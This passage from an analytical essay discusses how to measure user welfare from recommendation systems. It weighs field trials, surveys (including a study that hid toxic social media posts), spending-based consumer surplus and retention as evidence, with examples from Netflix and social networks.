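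*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives two reasons for using simulations instead of field experiments. Nobody can observe what a user would have experienced without a recommendation, and withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial concerns. But randomised trials can estimate the average effect of recommendations by comparing groups, and Netflix and Wayfair have withheld recommendations or updates from large numbers of people.

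A bigger obstacle may be that each improvement has a small effect. If a better predictor raised satisfaction by 0.01 SD, researchers would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their final survey. Only a platform could easily run a large enough survey, and outsiders could learn from it only if the platform published the result.

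### What surveys can show

Surveys can detect regret, which clicks can't, and can cover people who read without clicking, but the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The researchers asked 664 participants to complete standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen, non-toxic content had no such effect.

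The researchers think hiding these posts cut people off from what their friends and political allies were discussing. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who mainly used Facebook or X than for people who mainly used Reddit, where feeds depend less on personal relationships. The researchers converted the symptoms into lost quality of life, valued that loss using participants' incomes, and estimated a cost of about $158 per person.

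Yet the affected participants were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so a survey about the feed would probably have missed the harm. The payments people demanded in the 2022 study suggest something different, that some toxic posts make readers worse off. Both findings can be true if people dislike reading hostile posts but also lose something when they don't know what their friends are arguing about.

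The mental health result needs replication. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.25 SD, so the effect could be modest. Stray and colleagues, who used some of the same experimental software, found no effect on well-being from their five rankings combined. But most of those rankings didn't target toxic posts, and moving a friend's angry post down the feed may have a different effect from removing it.

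### What spending can show

When people pay for something, their choices show how they trade it off against other uses of their money. This gives a welfare measure in dollars with a natural zero. The weight-to-value test for feeds requires such a measure, and ordinary ratings don't provide one. Returns and repeat purchases also help show whether people were still satisfied later.

Total spending is a much worse measure of user welfare than consumer surplus. In Kaye's simulation, booking revenue hardly changed after hotels raised their prices, because customers made fewer bookings but paid more for each one. Yet customers' losses were equivalent to 5% of that revenue.

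Estimates of consumer surplus also assume that people choose what is best for them given what they know. This is fairly plausible when people buy a sofa, which most consider carefully, but less so when they scroll through a feed, where each choice takes a second and costs no money. Researchers can instead ask how much people would want to be paid to read certain posts, as in the toxic content study, but people who have never had to put a price on reading a post may give unreliable answers.

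### What retention can show

Retention reflects the whole experience of a service, including parts that no survey asks about. It is most informative when users can leave easily and must pay to stay, as with a monthly subscription. The increase in days with a play on Netflix is therefore better evidence of a benefit than the increase in hours alone, though neither shows how many people kept their subscriptions over the following year.

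Retention is less informative for a free social network, where people may stay because their friends do. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the feed. When the browser extension hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook and more on Reddit. Facebook's data would have shown lower engagement, but the users might have been better or worse off depending on what they found elsewhere.

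Even a rise in both visits and liked items can be hard to interpret. The Netflix improvements increased the number of titles people liked but slightly reduced the share they liked. If the extra viewing replaced time people would have spent bored, the number of liked titles is the better measure of what they gained. If it replaced sleep or time with friends, people could have liked more titles and still been worse off. To tell which happened, Netflix would have to find out what the extra viewing replaced.
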